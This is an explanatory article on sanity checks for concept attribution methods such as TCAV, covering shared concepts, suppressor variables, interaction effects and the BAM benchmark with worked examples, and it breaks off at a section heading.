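# Sanity checks for concept attribution: does a concept present in every class receive a low importance score?

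## Concept scores and the idea of a test with a known answer

Concept attribution methods explain a neural network's decisions in terms of properties people can name, such as "striped" or "contains a dog". Each method takes a trained model and a concept and returns a score for how much the concept matters to one of the model's outputs. Nobody can look up the correct score, so researchers build sanity checks, which are tests where they know beforehand, at least roughly, what a correct method should return.

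Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, trained a classifier to sort photographs into ten kinds of scene, including bamboo forest, bedroom and corn field. Every training image had a dog pasted in, so the dog was no help in telling one scene from another. The trained model classified bamboo forests correctly 95% of the time with the dog in the picture and 93% of the time without it. If an attribution method reported "dog" as a major reason for the answer "bamboo forest", that result would very probably be a false positive, which is a high importance score for a concept the model does not use. One can tell this without understanding the network's internals. The dog is a shared concept, meaning one that occurs in every class of the task.

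### Layers, logits and heatmaps

A neural network classifier is a chain of layers. The first layer takes in the pixel values. Each later layer combines the previous layer's outputs using weights learned in training, and outputs a new list of numbers called its activations. A layer with 500 units turns each image into a list of 500 activations, which one can picture as a point in 500-dimensional space.

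The last layer produces one number per class, the logit. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. If $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$, then its probability is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 7, 6 and 5 give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. So a concept can raise a class's logit without making that class more probable.

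The older way to explain an image classifier is a pixel heatmap, or saliency map. A simple version takes the derivative of a class's logit with respect to each pixel and colours the pixels by the result. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said et al., 2026) notes that such maps show which parts of an image a model uses but not which concepts it has detected there. A bright patch on a zebra's flank could be due to the stripes, the black-and-white colouring or the outline of the body. Some concepts also have no particular place in an image. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a classifier that scores photographs for "doctor", where a user might want to know whether the concept "woman" affected the score. And each heatmap covers a single image, so a user who wants to know how the model classifies zebras in general has to look through many heatmaps and form an impression.

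### TCAV step by step

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known concept attribution method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). The user first collects images that show the concept, such as photographs of striped things, and a set of reference images without it, usually random photographs. The concept does not have to be one of the model's classes or a label in its training data. For one of their experiments, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine.

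The user then picks a layer $l$ of the network, runs both sets of images through it, and records the activations, written $f_l(x)$ for an image $x$. The user fits a linear classifier to these activations to separate the concept images from the reference images with a flat boundary. The concept vector $v_C^l$ (often called a CAV, for "concept activation vector") is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing to the concept side. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) reports that the original code uses a linear support vector machine by default. Other researchers use logistic regression, or skip the classifier and subtract the average reference activations from the average concept activations.

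If the linear classifier separates the two sets well, the layer encodes the concept in some form. It does not follow that the model uses the concept for its decision. Schnoor and colleagues treat these as separate questions, and TCAV addresses the second one with derivatives. Let $h_{l,k}$ be the rest of the network, from layer $l$ up to the logit of class $k$. The sensitivity of class $k$ to concept $C$ at the image $x$ is

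$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v_C^l) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

This derivative measures how fast the logit changes as the activations move a tiny distance along the concept vector. The right-hand side is the convenient way to compute it. The gradient $\nabla h_{l,k}$ contains the logit's rate of change with respect to each activation, and its dot product with the concept vector gives the rate of change in the concept's direction.

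Each image of the class has its own sensitivity. To get one number for the whole class, TCAV counts how many of them are positive. With $X_k$ for the set of images of class $k$, the TCAV score is

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{\text{number of images } x \text{ in } X_k \text{ with } S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0}{\text{number of images in } X_k}$$

A toy example uses a two-unit layer and four zebra images. The striped images have average activations of (4, 5), and the reference images have average activations of (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), and scaling it to length one gives the concept vector (0.6, 0.8).

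| Zebra image | Gradient of the zebra logit | Sensitivity | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 | yes |
| 2 | (2, −1) | 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 | yes |
| 3 | (0.5, 1) | 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 | yes |
| 4 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 | no |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The score depends only on whether each sensitivity is positive, so image 2 contributes as much as image 3, although its sensitivity is less than half as large.

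A score near 1 means that moving towards the concept raises the class's logit for almost every image, and a score near 0 means that it almost never does. Reversing the concept vector in the example flips every sign and turns 0.75 into 0.25. A random direction is as likely to be any given vector as its reverse, so random directions score 0.5 on average, which makes 0.5 the neutral value.

A single random direction can still land far from 0.5, for instance when the gradients of all the class's images point roughly the same way. This is a real hazard, since the linear classifier will return some vector even if the "concept" images are a random handful. Kim and colleagues therefore relearn the concept vector many times, typically 500, with a fresh batch of random reference images each time. They then apply a two-sided t-test to ask whether the scores differ from 0.5 on average, and drop the concept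 if they do not. In one layer of the GoogleNet image classifier, this step removed "dotted" as an explanation for "zebra" despite its high score. (It does not remove all of the instability that comes from the draw of reference images, as Wenkmann and Garreau found.)

Captum's *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) on Imagenet Dataset and GoogleNet model*, a software library tutorial, shows a complete run on a real network. It uses 120 striped images, several sets of 120 random images and 50 zebra photographs. In three layers of GoogleNet, and against two different random sets, "striped" scores between 0.98 and 1 for the class "zebra". The tutorial compares this with scores of 0 to 0.02 for "random", but the contrast is weaker than it looks because, with only two sets, the vector for "random" is the "striped" vector reversed. The more useful comparison is with vectors that separate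 one random set from another. For those vectors, the tutorial reports overlapping scores and no significant difference.

Two programs called TCAV may not compute the same thing. The Captum run replaces the plain gradient with one averaged over several points between a baseline and the actual activations. The official TCAV code differentiates the softmax cross-entropy loss rather than the logit used in the paper's formula, according to the documentation of another library, PyTorch Concepts (*torch_concepts.nn.functional.tcav_score*). That loss is the negative logarithm of the class's probability, so it also depends on the other classes' logits, and the two versions can give a sensitivity opposite signs.

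### Other concept scores

Several other methods replace the count of signs with a different quantity, and the neutral value for each is 0. Integrated sensitivity, reviewed in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022), adds up the sensitivity along a path from activations without the concept to the actual ones, and weights it by how far the activations moved in the concept's direction. ConceptSHAP, from *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), measures how well a set of concepts accounts for the model's predictions and divides the credit among them with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint payoff. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes fitting a surrogate, a simple linear model that predicts the class from concept values, and reading its weights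 as importances. The causal concept effect is the average difference in the model's output between an intervention that adds the concept to the input and one that removes it.

These quantities can conflict for the same concept in the same model even when each is calculated correctly. A user then needs an outside standard to decide which one to trust.

### Why a known answer is needed

Researchers can test a classifier by comparing its predictions with the true labels, but *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes that there is no ground truth for what the correct explanation should be. Researchers have therefore proposed substitutes. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) cites a review that counts more than 400 evaluation metrics. Many of these measure how well an explanation reproduces the model's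 output. Miró-Nicolau et al. object that several explanations can do this about equally well and still give inconsistent accounts of how the model reached its output.

Judging whether an explanation makes sense by looking at it doesn't solve the problem either. Kim and colleagues showed this with images of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written at the bottom. They trained four networks, varying how often the caption matched the picture, and then tested each network on images without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network had relied on the picture. This gave them an approximate answer to compare with people's judgments. They then showed 50 people heatmaps from two of the networks and asked how important the picture and the caption had been to the model. People answered correctly 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when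 they were wrong as when they were right.

TCAV scores tracked the approximate answer closely in that experiment, which its inventors had designed. Concept vectors have done worse in some later tests. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained a skin-cancer classifier on photographs without a certain artefact, the view through a microscope lens. They then audited the model on images in which they had added the lens to some of the melanomas. The model cannot have learned to rely on a lens it never saw, so the importance of "microscope" should be about zero. Yet a linear probe, which scores a concept by how well one can read it off the activations, gave it up to 12% of the total importance, and two scores based on concept vectors stayed high as well. Rane and colleagues ran this test to promote their own method, ICON, which kept the figure below 1% in the last two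 layers. The known answer does not depend on ICON, though. (The model's output might still shift a little when a lens appears, but that is a different thing from a learned shortcut.)

"Microscope" is a believable explanation for a skin-cancer classifier, since such models do pick up on rulers, plasters and skin markings. Someone who saw the score without knowing how the model was trained would have had no reason to doubt it. Controlling the training data made it possible to detect the error.

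### From randomised models to shared concepts

The best-known early sanity check altered the model instead. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that an explanation of what a network has learned should change when the network loses what it has learned. For their model-randomisation test, they compute a heatmap for a trained network, replace the top layer's weights with random ones, and compute the heatmap again. They repeat this layer by layer down the network until no trained weights remain, and measure how similar each new heatmap is to the original.

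Plain gradients and GradCAM, a method that uses the last convolutional layer, changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed, even when the whole network was random. Their heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without a trained model. In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels and compared their heatmaps with those of networks trained on the real labels. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the handwritten digit in a picture, which looks like a sensible explanation.

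Later work has qualified the verdict on particular methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that results of the model-randomisation test depend on the images used, and that Guided Backpropagation passes a modified version in which each image contains several objects. Researchers have also applied the idea beyond heatmaps. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used it to test sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split a language model's activations into many features for people to interpret. In many settings, features from language models with random weights scored about as well on interpretability as those from trained models. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder instead, and its interpretability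 score fell only from 0.90 to 0.87.

However, the model-randomisation test is limited in what it can detect, because it checks only whether two explanations differ. A method that scored every concept's importance as the sum of all the network's weights would pass, since that sum changes when the weights do.

The shared-concept test keeps the trained model unchanged and uses a concept that carries no information about the class. If every image in all ten scene classes contains a dog, then knowing that an image contains a dog doesn't make any scene more or less likely. The concept's score should therefore be close to the method's neutral value, and a score well above it suggests a false positive. However, as Yang and Kim point out, a method that gave every concept the neutral value would also pass. The model-randomisation test would catch that method, because its scores would stay the same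 when the model was randomised.

The reasoning also has a gap, because a concept that carries no information about the class in the images can still influence the model, which is what an importance score is supposed to describe. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues separate these two kinds of ground truth: what determines the label in the data and what influences the model's prediction. Yang and Kim therefore tested whether the dog was unimportant to the model by removing it from the test images and measuring the change in accuracy. For bamboo forests, removing the dog had a small effect, lowering accuracy by two percentage points.

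## What score a shared concept should get, and when the expectation fails

It is reasonable to expect a neutral score for Yang and Kim's dog because dogs did not help predict the scene and the model hardly needed them. Neither fact follows from the dog being "present in every class". Both that phrase and the word "important" can mean several different things.

### Three ways to be present in every class

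A concept may appear in every image, as that dog did, in only some images but equally often in each class, or in every class at different rates. The table covers these cases for two classes, A and B, with the same number of images. The last two columns come from Bayes' rule. For instance, if 90% of A images and 10% of B images contain the concept, 90 out of every 100 images that contain it belong to A.

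| Presence | A images with the concept | B images with the concept | Probability of A if present | Probability of A if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In every image | 100% | 100% | 50% | no such images |
| Equally often | 30% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Very different rates | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Slightly different rates | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |

An image has a 50% chance of being an A before it is checked for the concept. The chance stays at 50% if the concept is in every image or occurs equally often in both classes, so in those cases the concept alone carries no information about the label. It does carry information if the rates differ. This is easy to miss when the concept appears in 90% of A images and 80% of B images, since most people would call it common to both classes, yet an image without it has only a one-in-three chance of being an A. A model is right to give this concept some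 weight, and a score above neutral would not be a false positive.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, directly compared equal and unequal rates of a translucent watermark. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. The watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one version, on half of each in another, and on none in the last. They tested every model on all three versions. The numbers below give the chance, in percent, that a model ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture, so guessing would give 50.

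| Watermarks in training | Test: 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Test: 50% of both | Test: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| 50% of both | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The model trained with uneven watermarks did best when they stayed uneven, and lost 13 points when both animals had them equally often. The model trained with even watermarks did about equally well on all three test sets, as one would hope for a concept that doesn't help with the task.

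Researchers had observed that very common concepts count for little before these tests existed. In *Action Classification via Concepts and Attributes*, Rosenfeld and Ullman (2016) trained detectors for thousands of objects on one photo collection, then used a weighted sum of the detectors' outputs to classify photographs of human actions, such as fishing or phoning. The few dozen most frequent objects, which included "man", "sky", "ground" and "tree", had small weights on average. Rosenfeld and Ullman's explanation was that these objects were "too common to be discriminative". Weights were larger for the next few hundred objects and smaller again for rare ones, probably because rare objects had less reliable detectors.

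This fits the expectation only loosely. Rosenfeld and Ullman counted how often each object appeared in the collection they used for the detectors, not in each action class. "Sky" is common overall, but it is presumably much more common in pictures of fishing than in pictures of people brushing their teeth. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) later gave the two quantities separate names, calling the frequency of a concept its prevalence and how diagnostic it is for a class its reliability.

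### Three ways to be important

"Important" could mean that the concept is informative about the true label. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) require a feature to have a statistical association with the label to count as important. This association depends only on the data, so one can check it before training a model.

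Importance could also mean that the concept is statistically related to the model's output. Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, define it this way and develop formal independence tests for it. They add a conditional version, which tests whether the concept is still related to the output once the other concepts are known. In their example, a model's "dog" output is related to "stick", but not once "tail" and "paws" are known. Photographs of dogs often include sticks, so "stick" and the "dog" output are related even if removing the stick from a picture would leave the output unchanged.

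In the remaining, causal sense, a concept is important if adding or removing it changes the model's output. The shared-concept test needs this sense of importance because the test checks whether a method describes the model correctly.

The data alone doesn't establish what score a concept should get. Yang and Kim trained a series of classifiers on ten scene classes, with dogs in one class, then two, and so on up to all ten. Bamboo forest always had dogs. With dogs in nine classes, a picture without a dog can only belong to the tenth, so a missing dog is very strong evidence against bamboo forest. Yet when they removed the dogs from the bamboo forest test pictures, accuracy went from 92% to 93%. With dogs in six classes, it fell from 95% to 81%. These figures are for a single class, so they are weak evidence of exactly where the effect vanishes. But in the nine-class case, the model doesn't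 seem to have relied on the dog, even though it was informative about the label.

Conversely, Clark and colleagues' model trained without watermarks was still affected by them. Its score fell from 89.8 to 87.1 when half of the test pictures had a watermark. It fell further, to 84.7, when the watermarks were mostly on dogs, which suggests that the mark tended to push the output towards "cat".

So the tester has to intervene on the concept and see what the model does. Yang and Kim did this for a scene classifier whose training pictures each contained one of ten kinds of object, with every kind in every scene class. When they removed the objects, the scene classifier's accuracy rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. The accuracy of a second classifier, trained to recognise the objects, dropped to 9.7%, about what guessing would achieve.

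The objects didn't help the scene classifier, but their influence wasn't exactly zero. For 86.7% of the pictures it had classified correctly, its confidence rose when the object was removed, possibly because the object had covered part of the scene. A method that scored the objects slightly below neutral would therefore be right, and a test that required exactly neutral scores would be too strict. Recording the change in output for each picture also helps, because accuracy reflects only changes large enough to alter an answer.

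A heatmap cannot replace this step. Clark and colleagues applied five pixel attribution methods to their watermarked test pictures. For all three kinds of model, the watermarked area received on average about twice the importance of the picture as a whole. Only training with uneven watermarks had made a model depend on them, but whether a model had trained with uneven or even watermarks explained at most 3% of the variation in that ratio.

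### When the model has never seen an image without the concept

If a concept is in every training image, the training data do not determine what the model does when it is missing. A small model with two classes shows why. Let $m$ be the logit of A minus the logit of B, so that the model answers A when $m$ is positive:

$$m = 4s + \beta c + b$$

Here $s$ is the real evidence, +1 for A images and −1 for B images. The variable $c$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if absent, and the model learns $\beta$ and $b$. Because $c$ is always 1 in training, $\beta$ and $b$ affect the training error only through their sum, $\beta + b$.

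With $\beta = 0$ and $b = 0$, the model gives 4 for every A image and −4 for every B image. It gives the same outputs with $\beta = 5$ and $b = -5$, so the two versions are indistinguishable on any amount of training data of this kind. Removing the concept leaves the outputs at 4 and −4 when $\beta = 0$, but lowers them to −1 and −9 when $\beta = 5$, so that version classifies every image as B.

In this example, plain gradient descent gives $\beta$ and $b$ identical updates because $c$ is always 1, so the gap between them never changes. If training brings their sum to 0, $\beta$ ends up at half the initial gap. Starting at $\beta = 0.2$ and $b = 0$ leaves $\beta = 0.1$, so removing the concept has little effect. This might partly explain why Yang and Kim's scene classifier performed so well without dogs. The same result isn't guaranteed in a deep network, because the units that respond to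 a dog also respond to other things, and training adjusts them for those things too.

This is less likely when a concept is in half of the images of each class. The model is then trained on images with and without the concept, and any needless $\beta$ produces errors that training reduces. The expected score is therefore more reliable for a concept that appears at equal rates across classes than for one that is always present, but there are two kinds of exception.

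### Interaction: equally frequent, yet decisive

Suppose a shoe factory trains a model to flag boxes that contain exactly one shoe of a pair. A box with a left shoe or a right shoe, but not both, should be flagged, and full and empty boxes should pass. If $L$ and $R$ are 1 when the left or right shoe is present and 0 otherwise, the output

$$f = L + R - 2LR$$

is 1 for boxes to flag and 0 for the rest. Its derivative with respect to $L$, which is the sensitivity to "left shoe", is $1 - 2R$.

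| Left shoe | Right shoe | Output | Sensitivity to "left shoe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 (pass) | +1 |
| yes | no | 1 (flag) | +1 |
| no | yes | 1 (flag) | −1 |
| yes | yes | 0 (pass) | −1 |

If all four kinds of box are equally common, half of the flagged boxes and half of the others contain a left shoe. The concept is therefore shared, and by itself it carries no information about whether a box is flagged. Yet adding or removing a left shoe changes the answer for every box.

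TCAV doesn't detect this. Half of the flagged boxes have a sensitivity of +1 and half have −1, so the TCAV score is 0.5 and the average sensitivity is 0. The causal concept effect is also 0, even though it uses real interventions, because adding a left shoe raises the output in boxes without a right shoe and lowers it in boxes with one. All of these methods would pass a test for a neutral score while missing a concept the model needs. A tester can detect the concept's effect by editing the images one at a time and averaging the absolute change in output, which here is 1.

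Interaction can also make a correct score look like a mistake. Suppose that 80% of all boxes contain a left shoe and 50% contain a right shoe, independently. Then 80% of the flagged boxes contain a left shoe, and so do 80% of the boxes that pass, so the concept still carries no information by itself. But 80% of the flagged boxes now have only a left shoe, which gives them a sensitivity of +1, and the TCAV score is 0.8. This score is correct, because adding a left shoe does raise the output in those boxes, but someone who expected 0.5 would call it a false positive.

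Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, point out that any measure that takes one variable at a time will miss information that exists only in a combination of variables. Shapley values do better. With two features, a feature's Shapley value is the average of what it adds alone and what it adds once the other is known. Take a box with only a left shoe, in the version where all four kinds of box are equally common. Learning only that the left shoe is present leaves the expected output at 0.5. Learning this when the right shoe is already known to be absent raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. "Left shoe" therefore gets a score of 0.25, the average of 0 and 0.5. In Teneggi and Sulam's terms, the concept is independent of the output by itself but dependent on it given the other shoe.

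### Noise cancelling: weight on a concept that has no effect

A model can also put weight on a concept in order to remove its influence. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, gave a minimal example from brain recordings. One channel measures the signal of interest $s$ plus a disturbance $d$, such as the heartbeat, so $x_1 = s + d$. Another channel measures only the disturbance, so $x_2 = d$. The best linear model subtracts one from the other:

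$$x_1 - x_2 = (s + d) - d = s$$

The weights are 1 and −1. Measuring importance by the size of the weights would make both channels equally important, although the second contains no information about the signal. Whether the model "uses" $d$ depends on which change one has in mind.

| Situation | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: $s = 1$, $d = 3$ | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| The disturbance itself rises to 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
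| Someone changes only $x_2$ to 5 | 4 | 5 | −1 |

A stronger heartbeat reaches both channels and cancels out. Tampering with the second channel alone breaks the cancellation, and the output even changes sign.

Variables like $x_2$, which improve a prediction without being informative about the label themselves, are called suppressor variables. They can have the largest weight in a model. In another example from the 2013 paper, the uninformative channel has a correlation of only 0.04 with the label, but the best linear classifier gives it twice the weight of the informative one. Including the uninformative channel raises the correlation between the model's output and the label from 0.83 to 0.92.

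In Martin and Haufe's version, a patient's blood glucose depends on whether they have diabetes and on what they ate for breakfast. Their simplified formula sets glucose at 85, plus 0.4 for every gram of carbohydrate, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus some noise. The expected reading is therefore 125 both for a healthy person who ate 100 grams and for a diabetic who ate nothing. A good model has to take breakfast into account to tell them apart, even though breakfast is unrelated to having diabetes in this example. Ordinary Shapley values then treat a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes. Martin and Haufe's modified version, which uses a diagram of what causes what, gives breakfast no importance.

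If the patient really eats more, the glucose reading also rises, and the model's adjustment cancels the increase. But if a clerk types the wrong breakfast into the record, the glucose reading stays the same and the diagnosis may change.

Wilming and colleagues later showed that many methods give suppressors a non-zero score, using formulas they derived for a two-class problem with correlated noise. If the noise in the two features has variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the best linear classifier's weights are about 0.70 for the informative feature and −0.71 for the suppressor. Gradients equal these weights. Permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures how much the model's performance drops, gives the suppressor a positive score.

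Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, add LIME, integrated gradients and several other popular methods to the list. They also note that deleting or altering the suppressor makes the model less accurate, so a removal test would seem to confirm the high score. To verify a score by intervention, the tester therefore has to change the concept in the image itself, so that the change reaches everything the concept normally affects. Altering one feature or activation on its own tests something different.

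People can disagree about whether a high score for a suppressor is an error. The model's formula contains $x_2$, and a developer deciding which inputs to keep should know that. Someone checking for discrimination needs a different answer. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a hiring model that puts weight on a protected attribute, which may be there to remove the attribute's influence from other inputs. Deleting the attribute could then make the output depend on it, just as dropping $x_2$ leaves an output of $s + d$. In the shared-concept test, the concept is $d$ itself, not the input $x_2$. Changing $d$ has no effect on the output, so its score should be neutral.

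Haufe and colleagues suggest that lighting, weather and objects covering part of the target may act as suppressors in images, and all of these could easily be shared concepts. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two units in a layer, and $d$ is brightness. A brighter picture raises both units equally, so the activations move in the direction (1, 1). The gradient of the output is (1, −1), and its dot product with (1, 1) gives the correct sensitivity of 0. But a concept vector that points along only the second unit, (0, 1), gives a sensitivity of −1 for every image. The result depends on how the vector is learned, because a classifier can detect brightness from the second unit alone.

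For linear models, the 2013 paper's remedy is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs. The result, called an activation pattern, measures how strongly each input varies together with the model's output. It is zero for the suppressor in the examples above. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends the approach to non-linear models.

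### Neutral values

With the misleading vector (0, 1), "bright" has a negative sensitivity for every image, so its TCAV score is 0. That is as far from neutral as a TCAV score can be, but a user who reads 0 as "unimportant" and 1 as "important" would think the method had passed the sanity check.

| Score | Neutral value | Meaning of a lower value |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for one image | 0 | moving towards the concept lowers the class output |
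| TCAV score | 0.5 | moving towards the concept raises the class output for fewer than half of the images |
| α-TCAV score | 0.5 | sensitivities are mostly negative, with those near 0 counting as about half |
| Integrated sensitivity | 0 | the concept has lowered the class output relative to the baseline |
| ConceptSHAP | 0 | adding the concept makes the set account for the predictions less well (unusual) |
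| Weight in a linear surrogate | 0 | the concept counts against the class in the surrogate |
| Causal concept effect | 0 | adding the concept lowers the output on average |

Wenkmann and Garreau note that a low TCAV score means a strong negative effect. One should therefore rank concepts by how far their scores are from 0.5, which makes 0.1 as strong a result as 0.9.

TCAV counts only positive sensitivities, so a sensitivity of zero doesn't count. If the concept vector is the correct one, (1, 1), every sensitivity in the brightness example is exactly 0, and the TCAV score is again 0. Schnoor and colleagues point out that the score can't distinguish this case from one where all sensitivities are negative. Their α-TCAV replaces the yes-or-no count with a smooth curve that equals 0.5 at zero, so it would return 0.5 here.

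Integrated sensitivity is more directly linked to removing the concept. In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) propose a version whose baseline is the image's own activations minus some amount of the concept vector. The score is the output for the actual activations minus the output for the baseline, so it is 0 exactly when subtracting that amount of the vector leaves the output unchanged. The score still depends on having the right concept vector, since subtracting (0, 1) in the brightness example would change the output.

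A score will rarely be exactly neutral, so one needs to estimate how much it can vary by chance. Schrouff and colleagues mention that the official TCAV code compares a concept's scores with those of random concept vectors, rather than with the fixed 0.5 used in the original paper. Even so, they found that an irrelevant concept could be significant. They trained a small network to distinguish horizontal from vertical bars, whose colour, red or green, was independent of their orientation. The network classified every test image correctly, but TCAV reported a significant influence of colour in two of the three layers. The sensitivities to colour were smaller than those to orientation, and were positive in two layers and negative in the third.

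Counting the negative and zero sensitivities separately helps explain a TCAV score near 0 for a shared concept. If nearly all are zero, there is no measured effect, and the score looks extreme only because TCAV treats zeros the same as negatives. If nearly all are negative, the result suggests that the concept lowers the model's output for the class, which an intervention on the images can test.

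## Building a test with a known answer and scoring a method on it

In ordinary photographs, dogs, rulers and bright skies usually appear more often in some classes than in others, by amounts that nobody controls. Yang and Kim therefore added the concept to photographs themselves. Their benchmark, Benchmarking Attribution Methods (BAM), consists of the edited photographs, models trained on them, and three metrics for scoring an attribution method. The bamboo forests with dogs come from this benchmark.

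### Planting objects in scenes

Yang and Kim cut objects out of MSCOCO, a collection of photographs with hand-marked object outlines, and pasted them into scene photographs from MiniPlaces. They used ten kinds of object, such as backpack, bird and dog, and ten kinds of scene. Each of the 100 combinations has 1,000 pictures, for a total of 100,000. About 90% are for training and the rest are for testing.

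Yang and Kim built the pictures so that the scene can't be predicted from the object. Every kind of object is equally common in every kind of scene. They scaled each object to between a third and a half of the scene picture and placed it at random, so its position doesn't help predict the scene either. They also discarded scene photographs that already contained one of the ten kinds of object, because backpacks, for example, might otherwise have been more common in bedrooms than in corn fields.

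The planted concept also has to be recognisable. Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, found that many MSCOCO cut-outs were tiny, unrecognisable fragments. They put each cut-out on a black background, ran an object detector on it, and kept it only if the detector classified it correctly with more than 50% confidence. Their enlarged benchmark, eBAM, has 53 kinds of object, 100 kinds of scene and about 2.6 million training images.

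Every BAM picture can be labelled by its object or its scene, so a picture of a dog in a bedroom is labelled "dog" for one model and "bedroom" for another. Yang and Kim trained an object model and a scene model on the same pictures. Both models used ResNet50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, and started from weights trained on the ImageNet photo collection. The object model has to recognise the dog, but for the scene model the dog is a shared concept. A method that gives "dog" the same importance in both models must be wrong about at least one of them.

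Yang and Kim use a series of ten scene models with dogs in one to ten classes. They call the share of classes with the planted feature its commonality, $k$, which ranges from 0.1, where only bamboo forests have dogs, to 1, where all ten classes do.

According to the *BAM* software package's PyPI page, the classes without dogs contain no pasted object. For $k$ below 1, the pictures with a dog are therefore the only ones with a pasted object, and a model could rely on the sharp outline of the cut-out instead of the dog. The concept vector has the same ambiguity, because Yang and Kim learned it from 100 pictures with a pasted dog and 100 with no pasted object. Using pictures with other pasted objects as the reference images would force the vector to represent the dog itself.

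### Checking what the models use

Before judging any explanation, the tester has to confirm that the models behave as intended. Yang and Kim did this by testing the models on images with the objects removed, and on images with the objects kept but the scenes replaced with plain grey. Guessing gives about 10% accuracy.

| Model | Object in scene | Scene only | Object on grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on object labels | 91.1% | 9.7% | 93.1% |
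| Trained on scene labels | 94.0% | 95.5% | 9.8% |

Each model's accuracy falls to chance when the part of the image its labels describe is removed, and rises slightly when the rest is removed. The shared-concept test only requires that the scene model does not rely on the objects, but the object model's drop to chance without them also matters because it shows that the objects are not too small or distorted for a network to use.

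One weakness of the removal test is that the scene model was not trained on any pictures without an object. It was trained on each scene with all ten kinds of object, so replacing the dog with a backpack would be a fairer test of "dog" in particular. Both pictures would then be like those in its training data.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019, *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth*) criticize benchmarks of this type for assuming that a network cannot learn to use an irrelevant object. If it has learned to, a heatmap that highlights the object correctly describes a badly trained network. Yang and Kim's removal test answers much of this objection because it checks the trained model instead of relying on the design of the data. But overall accuracy can hide effects on individual pictures, and for those pictures a heatmap that highlights the object could be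 correct.

The same check on the ten dog models gives these accuracies for bamboo forests:

| $k$ | Accuracy with the dog | Accuracy without the dog | Loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97% | 78% | 19 |
| 0.2 | 98% | 77% | 21 |
| 0.3 | 96% | 81% | 15 |
| 0.4 | 95% | 75% | 20 |
| 0.5 | 96% | 78% | 18 |
| 0.6 | 95% | 81% | 14 |
| 0.7 | 92% | 93% | −1 |
| 0.8 | 93% | 93% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 92% | 93% | −1 |
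| 1.0 | 95% | 93% | 2 |

The loss looks more like a step than the general decrease with $k$ that Yang and Kim describe. The model loses 14 to 21 points up to $k = 0.6$ and almost nothing from 0.7 onwards. Each class has about 100 test pictures, so one picture is worth about one point, and the standard error of an accuracy of 93% is about 2.5 points. The differences among the last four rows could easily be chance, but the jump between 0.6 and 0.7 is too large for that. The jump could still depend on the particular training runs, because the package contains only one model for each $k$.

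The accuracies suggest that giving the dog about the same score at $k = 0.1$ and $k = 0.6$ is roughly right. Someone who expected importance to decline evenly, rather than in a step, would mark a method down for this.

### The model contrast score

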